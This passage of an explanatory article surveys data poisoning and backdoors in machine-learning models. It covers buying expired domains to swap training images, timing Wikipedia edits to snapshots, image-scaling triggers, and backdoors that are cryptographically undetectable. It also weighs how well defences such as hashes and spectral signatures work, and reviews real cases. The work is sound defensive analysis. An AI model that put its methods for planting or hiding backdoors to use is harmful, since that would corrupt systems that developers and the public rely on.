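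The researchers chose ten classes, such as "apple", that each appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images hosted on cheap expired domains. For each class, they replaced 1,000 of those images with a single unrelated photograph in their own copy of LAION-400M, keeping the captions. They then trained a CLIP-type model on the altered data. The attack worked for six of the ten photographs, which the model assigned to the wrong class. In a second test, they paired ten harmless photographs with captions that LAION had flagged as unsafe, and a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images blocked nine of them.

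So an attacker doesn't need to write the captions, and 1,000 pictures are only 0.00025% of the dataset. But the success rate is rough because it comes from only ten targets in one trained model. Like the earlier three-picture attack, this one targeted an exact photograph in the training data, not new pictures of a marked sign.

The study didn't test road signs, but we can infer from it that to teach a model that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed-limit sign, the attacker would have to put the picture where the caption already mentions a speed limit. With the caption "stop sign at a junction", the picture would be a correct example of a stop sign. With the caption "our holiday in Crete", it would teach the model to associate the sign with Crete, a false association that wouldn't help this attacker.

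Of the 40,000 pictures available for $60, an attacker can therefore use only those with suitable captions to mislabel a stop sign. If one caption in 10,000 mentioned a speed limit, a typical selection of that size would contain four. The attacker could search the list for suitable captions instead of taking the cheapest pictures, but it is unknown how many are on expired domains. A few hundred might be enough if the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share of the dataset. Clean-label poisoning doesn't solve the shortage, because an altered picture of a speed-limit sign also needs a speed-limit caption.

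### Looking for real attacks

To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and whose pictures had changed.

The original pictures from Conceptual Captions were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten pictures, only one fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, added two more. Both domains had the same owners as before, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

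LAION-400M was harder to check because so much of it had changed. By August 2022, nine months after the baseline version, the researchers found 183 million modified pictures, about 45% of the dataset. They examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one modified picture, including the 700 with the most, and none looked malicious. That makes a large attack of this kind unlikely up to then, but a small one could have gone unnoticed in the domains they didn't examine.

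Accidental changes can have similar effects. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that some image addresses in Conceptual Captions now return a picture with the words "this image is no longer available", so anyone downloading the dataset gets that picture paired with the original caption. The researchers also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. They suspected that the repetition had accidentally created a backdoor, so they searched for a pattern that would make a model assign that caption to other pictures.

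The pattern they recovered worked on 92.38% of test pictures with their own model. A second pattern worked on 98.92% with a publicly released model trained on a larger dataset from the same family. These rates alone don't show that the repeated pictures were the cause, because a search can often find a pattern that fools a model trained on clean data, as the stop-sign stickers did. The researchers also found that the patterns matched the cake, which is better evidence. The pictures got into the dataset, and apparently affected a public model, without anyone having to plan it.

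### Edits timed for a snapshot

The other method in the 2023 study, frontrunning poisoning, applies to sites where an attacker can change something only briefly. Volunteers on Wikipedia undo many malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes regularly. If a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later.

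Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would copy a given article. They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had undone past changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers calculated these figures without making any edits. They call the calculation conservative because it allows only one attempt per article, but they say that bans and limits on editing would keep anyone from reaching such percentages. An attacker trying to change only a few hundred articles would be much more likely to avoid those limits.

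Frontrunning matters less than split-view poisoning for images of road signs, because Wikipedia's snapshots mainly supply text for language models. However, some of the image lists include many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

### Where traffic-sign pictures come from

Public traffic-sign datasets are mostly distributed as files, and researchers or companies took most of the pictures. *Traffic Sign Interpretation in Real Road Scene* (2023) traces the German benchmark to more than 50,000 images that researchers collected in Germany, and a large Chinese dataset to street-view panoramas from the technology company Tencent. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes the DFG dataset, which uses pictures that a company took to maintain an inventory of road signs. For *ROADWork* (2024), a dataset of road works, researchers combined their own photographs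 with some from a company's open dataset, and people verified the labels.

An outsider can't add a photograph to such a collection just by putting it online, but may be able to label the photographs already in it. *Crowd Sourcing based Active Learning Approach for Parking Sign Recognition* (2018) used pictures from Google Street View and had an online crowd mark the parking signs in them. A contributor could have entered false labels, although the researchers trained the crowd first.

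Mapillary's traffic-sign dataset is the closest to the public image library of the popular account, because its 100,000 pictures come from members' uploads. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, describe how they built it. A program first chose pictures from around the world, with a target for each country and a minimum distance between pictures. Fifteen trained annotators then worked in three steps:

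1. They rejected unsuitable pictures, such as very blurred ones.
2. They drew a box around every sign.
3. They chose the sign's class by matching it to a template.

At least two annotators saw each sign. In a separate check of 5,000 pictures with 26,000 signs, another annotator found that 0.5% of the boxes needed correcting, that the first annotator had missed 0.89% of signs, and that 2.45% of the boxes were false alarms. These figures don't measure how often annotators chose the right class.

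An attacker could upload a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it, but the annotators would almost certainly label it "stop". That rules out the *BadNets* method unless the attacker can also influence the labelling. Clean-label poisoning remains possible, but the selection method makes it difficult. Barni and colleagues altered about 1% of their traffic-sign training set. In the Mapillary training set of 36,589 fully labelled pictures, 1% would be about 370, and the program would have to choose all of them from everything members had uploaded. The minimum distance also prevents an attacker from supplying hundreds of pictures of one crossing.

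The labels in 47,547 of the pictures were checked less closely. A program copied them from nearby pictures that people had already labelled, by working out which boxes showed the same physical sign. This should still give a marked stop sign the label "stop". Later users may add their own checks. For *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), researchers searched part of the dataset again for signs that the first annotators had missed, and had professional annotators answer further questions about each sign.

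Mapillary also supplies the image files themselves, so an attacker can't change them by buying an expired domain. The $60 result therefore does not apply to Mapillary's dataset or to any other traffic-sign dataset whose makers distribute the files. This is an inference from how the datasets work, since Carlini and colleagues studied none of them.

An attacker may still have an indirect route. A developer could take a model trained on billions of web pictures and retrain it on a carefully checked set of road signs. A backdoor from the web pictures might survive the retraining, as one partly did in *BadNets* when a network was retrained on Swedish signs. Public research datasets are also a poor guide to what car manufacturers use, since a manufacturer can collect and label its own pictures.

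### Integrity checks and what they cost

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The people who compile the list compute the hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each picture $x_i$ and publish it next to the link. A developer who later downloads a picture $x'_i$ from that link keeps it only if

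$$H(x'_i) = h_i$$

A hash check rejects a picture that an attacker has swapped, but it also rejects one that its honest owner has resized or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million pictures from the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions and tried to download them again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who checked hashes would have thrown away 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them probably harmless.

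Web documents have the same problem. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic texts, tried to download a sample of its sources again. Of the PDF files it could still get, 56% were identical to the archived copies. These identical files made up only 23% of all the PDFs in the sample.

COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to a picture. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider the hash a real defence.

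Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two of the face datasets already had cryptographic hashes when the study began. The researchers examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six could verify the hashes.

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes of their images: two versions of Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. According to the researchers, LAION made its hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper.

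The paper's peer reviewers were concerned that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, since software developers have long used hashes to check downloads. But the reply matters more to whether an outsider could get pictures into a dataset.

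A hash also can't show whether a picture changed before the hash was computed. LAION (2024) says that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, in response to the study, while the links come from web crawls up to September 2022. If someone had swapped a picture in between, LAION would have hashed the replacement. LAION also names MD5 and SHA-1, which are older and weaker hash functions than the SHA-256 that Carlini and colleagues report.

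In December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION compared the dataset's hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. These links had passed LAION's automatic filters, which is a reason to doubt that such filters would stop a carefully made poisoned picture.

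Storing the pictures in one place would avoid the problem of changed links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, which is easier because nobody holds copyright in its pictures. Storing the pictures would be much harder for a list of billions that belong to other people.

To counter frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could wait before releasing a snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, editors make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave roughly a fifth as much vandalism. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because the attacker couldn't predict when to edit. Neither measure would stop an edit that looks reasonable to a human reader, and both would work less well for articles that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia,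 the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness when the team reported it.

Developers still assemble datasets from links in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports downloading about 283 million pictures from DataComp's links, 76.1% of those tried. DataComp's CommonPool list includes a SHA-256 hash for each picture, which its makers describe as a safeguard against poisoning. Other lists have less protection. *Theia* (2026) uses pictures from Incidents1M, which its makers distribute as labels and links. The download program replaced dead links with others from the list and checked that each file was complete, but a complete file containing a different picture would pass that kind of check.

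The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned about these attacks in *AI Data Security*, guidance it issued on 22 May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance contains ten recommendations and treats the supply of outside data as one of three main areas of risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). CPO Magazine reports that the guidance covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and describes them as methods that attackers "have been seen using". Carlini and colleagues' search doesn't support that description, since it found a speculator's advertisements and some re-encoded pictures.

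## Why a developer may not notice

After poisoned pictures have reached a training set, through an expired domain or some other route, the developer can still catch them by measuring the classifier's accuracy, looking at the pictures, or running a program that searches the data or the finished classifier for signs of tampering. Each check works well against some poisons and badly against others.

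### Accuracy tests

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer measured how much two kinds of poisoning lower a classifier's test score. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test pictures from each of two collections of small grey pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures. In one attack, they gave randomly chosen pictures random wrong labels. In the other, a backdoor in the style of *BadNets*, they put a 3-by-3-pixel white square in the bottom right corner of each poisoned picture and changed its label to a fixed class.

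They trained three fairly simple classifiers. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine separate the classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees (100 in this case). These are the results for digits with 20% of the training pictures poisoned:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, wrong labels | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Backdoor success |
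|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

For logistic regression, the wrong labels reduced the number of correctly classified test pictures by 141 out of 2,000, and the backdoor reduced it by five. A score of 90% on 2,000 pictures is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so a loss of five pictures is too small to notice. Smaller doses were even harder to notice. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, no backdoor lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points on either collection, and all of them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

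The wrong labels hardly changed the random forest's accuracy, so an accuracy test can miss indiscriminate poisoning too. That matters less, because an attack meant to lower accuracy has failed if accuracy stays the same.

The drop in accuracy is also harder to notice than the table suggests, because a developer sees only one of the table's columns. A developer who trains logistic regression on the mislabelled digits gets 83% and doesn't know that clean data would have given 90%. A mediocre score is weak evidence of an attack, since the linear support vector machine scored only 76.65% on the clothing pictures without any poison. The developer can see the drop only by comparing against an earlier version of the dataset or a trusted classifier.

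*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process program code, warns that existing attacks could even lead developers to prefer a model trained on poisoned data over a clean one. Every attack tested in the study succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

Checking each class separately can at least reveal side effects, such as the *BadNets* detector's fall in accuracy on speed-limit signs.

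### Looking at the pictures

Opening pictures at random works well against mislabelled poisons as long as there are enough of them. If a share $p$ of the training set is poisoned, a reviewer who opens $n$ random pictures sees at least one poisoned picture with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A reviewer who opens pictures at random needs to open 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture if 5% are poisoned, 299 if 1% are, and about 30,000 if 0.01% are. Checking 30,000 pictures would take one person weeks, and poisoning 0.01% was enough to create a backdoor in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.

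Even a reviewer who sees a poisoned picture may not recognise an attack. Unpoisoned datasets also contain labelling mistakes, so one aeroplane labelled "bird" doesn't prove that someone tampered with the data. The reviewer would have to notice that several of the mislabelled pictures share a mark, and the mark can be tiny. In Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, one such mark is a single grey pixel that could pass for part of a cloud, and another is a brown pixel that looks like dirt on a car.

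In clean-label poisoning, the poisoned images have correct labels, so a reviewer can't find them by looking for wrong ones, though the images often contain visible smears or patterns. An image-scaling attack can hide those as well, because the reviewer sees the original image while the network receives a resized version that looks different.

### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

A network usually accepts pictures of one fixed size, so the training program shrinks larger ones. The quickest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps single pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues shrank pictures of German traffic signs from 800 by 800 pixels to 64 by 64, which keeps 4,096 of 640,000 pixels, or 0.64%. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls everything the network receives but hardly changes the full-size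 picture.

Let $S$ be the original picture and $T$ the small picture that the attacker wants the network to get. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that produces it:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert \Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The condition is that no pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from $T$ by more than $\epsilon$. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the solution is easy to calculate because the program always keeps the pixels from the same positions.

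Reif and colleagues hid three kinds of change in this way. Their network scored 97.14% on ordinary signs when they trained it without poison.

| What appears after shrinking | Label | Pictures altered | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small yellow shape | Wrong (speed limit 100) | 5% of the training set | 97.08% | 99.03% |
| A small green rectangle | Correct | 30% of one class, about 1% of the training set | 95.66% | 93.46% |
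| A sign from a different class | Correct for the full-size picture | All pictures in two classes | 84.94% | 98.41% and 99.58% |

A careful reviewer could still catch the yellow-shape attack, because the shape is hidden but the wrong label is not. The full-size picture shows, say, a stop sign with the label "speed limit 100". Exchanging whole signs would fool the reviewer, but the network would then fail the accuracy test, since it gets nearly every ordinary sign in the two classes wrong.

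The green rectangle is the most worrying of the three because it gets past both checks. The picture looks normal, its label is right, and accuracy falls by 1.5 points. With half of the class altered, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points and the attack succeeded 99.81% of the time. The attack does need a fair number of altered pictures, and with 5% of the class altered it succeeded 22.85% of the time. These rates are still surprisingly high, because Tsipras and colleagues had found that a plain trigger on correctly labelled pictures mostly fails on CIFAR-10. Reif and colleagues don't explain why it did so much better on traffic signs.

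They also put real stickers on real signs. They report that a yellow sticker made the network trained on yellow shapes classify the signs as "speed limit 100" reliably and in varied light, but they don't say how many photographs they used. Pink and green stickers had no effect on that network. A developer who tested the classifier on signs with stickers would therefore miss the attack unless one of the stickers happened to be the right colour.

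Reif and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible to people, but they report no test with reviewers. They also say the picture must not be displayed at too high a resolution, so somebody who zoomed in might see a grid of odd dots. The attack also needs source pictures much larger than the network's input. The researchers met this requirement by enlarging every picture in the dataset to 800 by 800 pixels, but an outsider who contributes a few photographs can't enlarge everyone else's.

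The simplest countermeasure is to show reviewers the shrunken picture, since the network learns from that version and the trigger is plainly visible in it. The developer can also prevent the attack without detecting it. *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024) lists scaling methods that average all the pixels, though these are slower and can blur the picture. Cropping the picture before shrinking it also works, because the program then keeps different pixels. Many road-sign systems crop a wider scene down to the sign before classifying it, so an attacker would have to predict the crop exactly.

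### Frequency analysis and its false alarms

The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which makes them detectable. Any picture can be described as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Slow waves capture gradual changes, such as a darkening sky, and fast waves capture fine repeated detail, such as a brick wall. Dots at a fixed spacing add strong waves at frequencies that depend on the spacing. A developer who knows the size to which the program shrinks pictures can calculate those frequencies and measure how strong the waves are there.

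Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested this on photographs from ImageNet. They used half of their pictures to set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless ones would trigger it, and measured performance on the other half. When the attack replaced the whole picture, their best method made no mistakes. When it added only a small black box, as a backdoor attacker would, the best frequency method classified 89.81% of pictures correctly. Half of the test pictures were harmless and nearly all of those passed, so the method must have found about 81% of the altered ones. Combining it with a method that compares neighbouring pixels raised the share of altered pictures found to 86%, with 2% false alarms.

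Those rates are less useful when only a few pictures are altered. Suppose a method finds 81% of altered pictures and wrongly flags 1.07% of harmless ones. If 500 pictures in a training set of 50,000 are altered, it flags about 400 of them along with 530 harmless ones, and the developer can throw all of these away. If only five pictures are altered, it flags four of them along with more than 500 harmless ones. The developer can still throw away everything flagged and lose only about 1% of the training set, but can no longer tell from the flags whether there was an attack.

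The false-alarm rate could be much higher on web pictures. Reif and colleagues found similar peaks in ordinary traffic-sign pictures that had already been shrunk, even to half their original size, and in low-quality pictures. Websites routinely shrink their pictures, so an alarm often means only that a picture has been resized.

### Spectral signatures

Programs that detect poisons generally use the network itself. A network trained on poisoned data has learned to respond strongly to the trigger, so its features may separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones even when their pixels don't. Tran and colleagues proposed a method based on this, called spectral signatures. Unlike *BadNets*, their paper assumes that the developer trains the network and the attacker only supplies data.

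Imagine a class "bird" with 5,000 real birds and 250 aeroplanes that carry a trigger and the wrong label. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. Take every picture $x_i$ labelled "bird" and record its features $R(x_i)$ from one of the network's late layers.
3. Subtract the average features of the class, $\hat{R}$, from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. (In the mathematics, $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has these differences as its rows.)
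5. Give every picture an outlier score, which measures how far it lies from the average along that direction.
6. Discard the pictures with the highest scores, do the same for every other class, and train a new network on the rest.

The score is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

It works because a compact group far from everything else stretches the class in its own direction, so $v$ tends to point towards the aeroplanes. Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which some cut-off separates the two groups almost completely. If $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that

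$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% of the class poisoned, the formula requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart, and with 1%, about 24. The constant 6 is generous, so the method may still work when the averages are much closer. But the formula does show that poisoned pictures are harder to find when there are fewer of them, because they have less influence on the direction $v$.

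They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned pictures in one class. It removed every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 runs in their main table. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but that backdoor had succeeded only 74% of the time before the pictures were removed. After retraining, the attack success rate in all 16 runs was within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained without the poisoned pictures. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". That is encouraging for road signs, where a class such as "speed limit" can contain signs that look different.

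The developer has to guess the maximum number of poisoned pictures, and the method discards 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 pictures, of which at least 3,500 are harmless. That is about 7% of the dataset, and clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93% without them. But the method discards just as many pictures from a dataset with no poison, so cleaning the data this way doesn't show the developer whether anyone attacked.

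A developer might be able to detect poisoning from a class's singular values, which measure how widely its features spread in the main directions. The researchers list these values for two classes. Without poison, the largest value was 7% above the second largest for birds and 14% above it for cats. With poison, it was 34% above for birds and 83% above for cats. A developer could calculate this gap without a clean copy of the dataset, but two classes are far too few to set a threshold for detecting poison.

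Spectral signatures do much worse against poisons that resemble the class they are placed in. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the training pictures. It reports a test of spectral signatures on a class of 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. The search was limited to that class, and the method could discard 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes it found none of the 100, and in the best case it found almost half. Discarding 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17, so the poisoned pictures must usually have been closer to the class average than the clean ones.

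SAGE found nearly all the clean-label poisons in its tests, but it needs confirmed examples of poison, and a developer who suspects nothing has none.

### Clustering and trigger reconstruction

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, uses the same features. It splits each class's pictures into two groups by the similarity of their features. A clean class tends to divide into two groups of comparable size with no clear gap between them. The poisoned speed-limit class from the earlier example would probably divide into 900 real speed-limit signs and 100 stop signs with a yellow square. A person can then open a few pictures from the small group, which is far quicker than sampling the whole dataset. Like spectral signatures, the method depends on the poisoned pictures having unusual features, and a clean class that contains a rare variety can look suspicious.

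A developer who has downloaded a finished network has no training pictures to search. Trigger reconstruction, which became well known through a 2019 method called Neural Cleanse, examines the network instead. For each class $t$, the program searches for a small pattern $v$ that makes the network assign almost any picture to that class:

$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, J\big(f_\theta(x+v),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert v\rVert_1$$

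The first term is the usual penalty, averaged over a set of clean pictures, with $t$ in place of the correct label. The second adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, which favours small patterns. The pattern has to cover much of the sign to make a network without a backdoor answer "speed limit" for every picture. If a patch the size of a yellow square is enough for "speed limit" while every other class needs a large one, the network probably has a backdoor. As with the stop-sign stickers, a small pattern can also work on a network without a backdoor, so false alarms are to be expected.

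Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, had plenty of them. Their triggers were accessories such as sunglasses and hats. Their program reconstructs a rough pattern from 200 clean pictures, then looks through a catalogue of accessories for the one that fits it best. If that accessory makes the network give the same wrong answer for more than 80% of faces, the program reports a backdoor. In a test on ten poisoned and ten clean networks, they report a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. (Ten networks can't give exactly 94%, so "nearly all" is a safer reading.)

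The program raised the alarm on about half of the clean networks. Raj and colleagues suggest that it had found accidental backdoors, accessories that fool the network although nobody planned it. They may well be right, and a developer would want to know about such weaknesses, but the alarm doesn't help the developer decide whether somebody tampered with the network.

Attackers who know which defence a developer uses can often adapt their poison to weaken it.

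### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better programs might replace all of these, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a perfect detector is impossible for some backdoors if certain widely trusted assumptions in cryptography hold.

Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier that works well and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and get it approved. "Undetectable" means that no program with a realistic running time can tell this classifier from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. They gave three constructions:

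| Construction | Which classifiers | What the inspector may examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any | Only the answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosines | All parameters and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | Another type with one hidden layer | All parameters and the training data | Finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard |

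A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier and overrides it when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Random testing will practically never produce a valid signature. The construction requires only a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions. However, someone who examines the network's internals may notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

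The construction with random Fourier features hides the backdoor even from an inspector who can read every parameter. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest one draws each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Without knowing $k$, telling these numbers apart from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Unless those problems turn out to be easy, every efficient detector, including spectral signatures,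 must fail.

This strong result concerns a different attacker, a company that trains the model or at least controls the random numbers that go into it. Somebody who plants pictures in a public image library can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, and they cite spectral signatures as the reason. The two constructions that remain undetectable under full inspection also apply only to networks whose first layer stays random, whereas training changes every layer of an image network. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could persist through ordinary training. Their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible is therefore too broad if taken to cover all backdoors.

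*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker cannot get the same protection through mislabelled training examples alone. If a training program learns a secret trigger rule from $m$ labelled examples, a defender with $m$ such examples can run the same program and get a network that recognises the trigger. The attacker therefore cannot teach the network a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

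Kaneko tried this on language models, using a trigger rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than guessing. The models could still recall much of their training data, but this didn't help with new lists.

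The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, which an unsuspecting developer lacks. The proof removes one reason for pessimism about planted pictures, but it is about reconstructing a trigger and doesn't provide a way to detect one. It also doesn't cover pictures that an attacker has specially optimised, as in many clean-label attacks.

### Which poisons a careful developer would catch

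A developer who keeps an older, trusted dataset for comparison would probably notice indiscriminate poisoning that does real harm. The developer should also find a *BadNets*-style backdoor with wrong labels on 1% of the pictures, since a reviewer would see a mislabelled sign within a few hundred pictures and filtering by spectral signatures would remove most of the rest. The same backdoor is much harder to find when it is a few hundred pictures among hundreds of millions. Nobody can look through that many, and Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures only on poisoned shares of about 0.5% of the dataset or more.

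Correctly labelled poisons are likely to go unnoticed even when they make up 1% of the training data. They don't noticeably lower the model's accuracy, a reviewer will see little wrong with them, and the programs that reliably detect them need a confirmed example first. A developer who shrinks pictures with an averaging method can at least rule out the kind of poison that is hidden in a picture until it is scaled down.

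A developer who downloads a finished network is in the weakest position, because the only available checks are accuracy tests and trigger reconstruction. *BadNets* and the undetectability proof both concern this case, so the strongest evidence that a developer would never notice comes from attacks in which the attacker supplied the whole model.

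## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Confirming a case of data poisoning requires evidence that somebody deliberately planted false or doctored material, that a developer trained a system on it, and that the training changed the system's behavior. Most reported cases include good evidence of the planting but very little about the training, and some probably involve no training at all.

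### Looking up a falsehood and learning it

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. In a step called retrieval, a program finds a few relevant pages and copies text from them into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that text. A false page can make the answer wrong, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, and the problem goes away when the page drops out of the search results. False training data changes the parameters, so its effects remain even when search is turned off.

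In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an entirely made-up web article about which technology reporters are best at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating its claims. A day is far too short to collect a page, train a new model on it and release the model, so Gemini had almost certainly looked the article up, and this was not a case of poisoned training data, despite Schneier's title.

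AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which groups coordinating online to mislead AI systems got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current web pages, so this claim too probably came from retrieved pages rather than from training data.

Some sources use "data poisoning" for the corruption of data a model retrieves as well as data it is trained on. *Data poisoning*, a web page by the security company Vectra AI, covers any data that a model "learns from or retrieves". That definition makes sense for a company protecting a chatbot, because the user gets a false answer either way. But a list of cases compiled on that definition can't be used to estimate how often anyone corrupts a training set.

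| Case | What people did | Did it reach training data? | Measured effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Fed it racist messages | Probably | None, though its posts were public |
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Reported spam as "not spam" in bulk | Probably | None |
| Nightshade | Altered their own pictures before posting them | Unknown | Only in the laboratory |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Served faulty code to web crawlers | Unknown | None |
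| Pravda network | Published millions of pro-Russian articles | It reached a web archive that developers train on | One model could repeat some state-linked text nearly word for word |

### Tay, Gmail and the count from 2022

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot, Tay, that was meant to pick up the conversational style of 18- to 24-year-olds by talking to them. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) reports that users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and that within 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets it was denying the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down, apologised, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company never disclosed what the vulnerability was.

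Microsoft confirmed the attack on its chatbot Tay, but the mechanism is still uncertain. If Tay adjusted its parameters after each conversation, the users poisoned its training. If it stored recent messages and reused them, the attack was closer to poisoning a retrieval system. The attack was also very different from the popular account of data poisoning, since the attackers hid nothing and used no trigger, and Microsoft noticed within a day.

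Spammers' attempts to mislead Gmail's filter with wrong labels resemble the poisoning that researchers study. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or "not spam", and the filter learns from these labels. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers were outsiders with an obvious financial motive, and the account comes from the company they attacked. Bursztein gave no figure for how much spam got through as a result.

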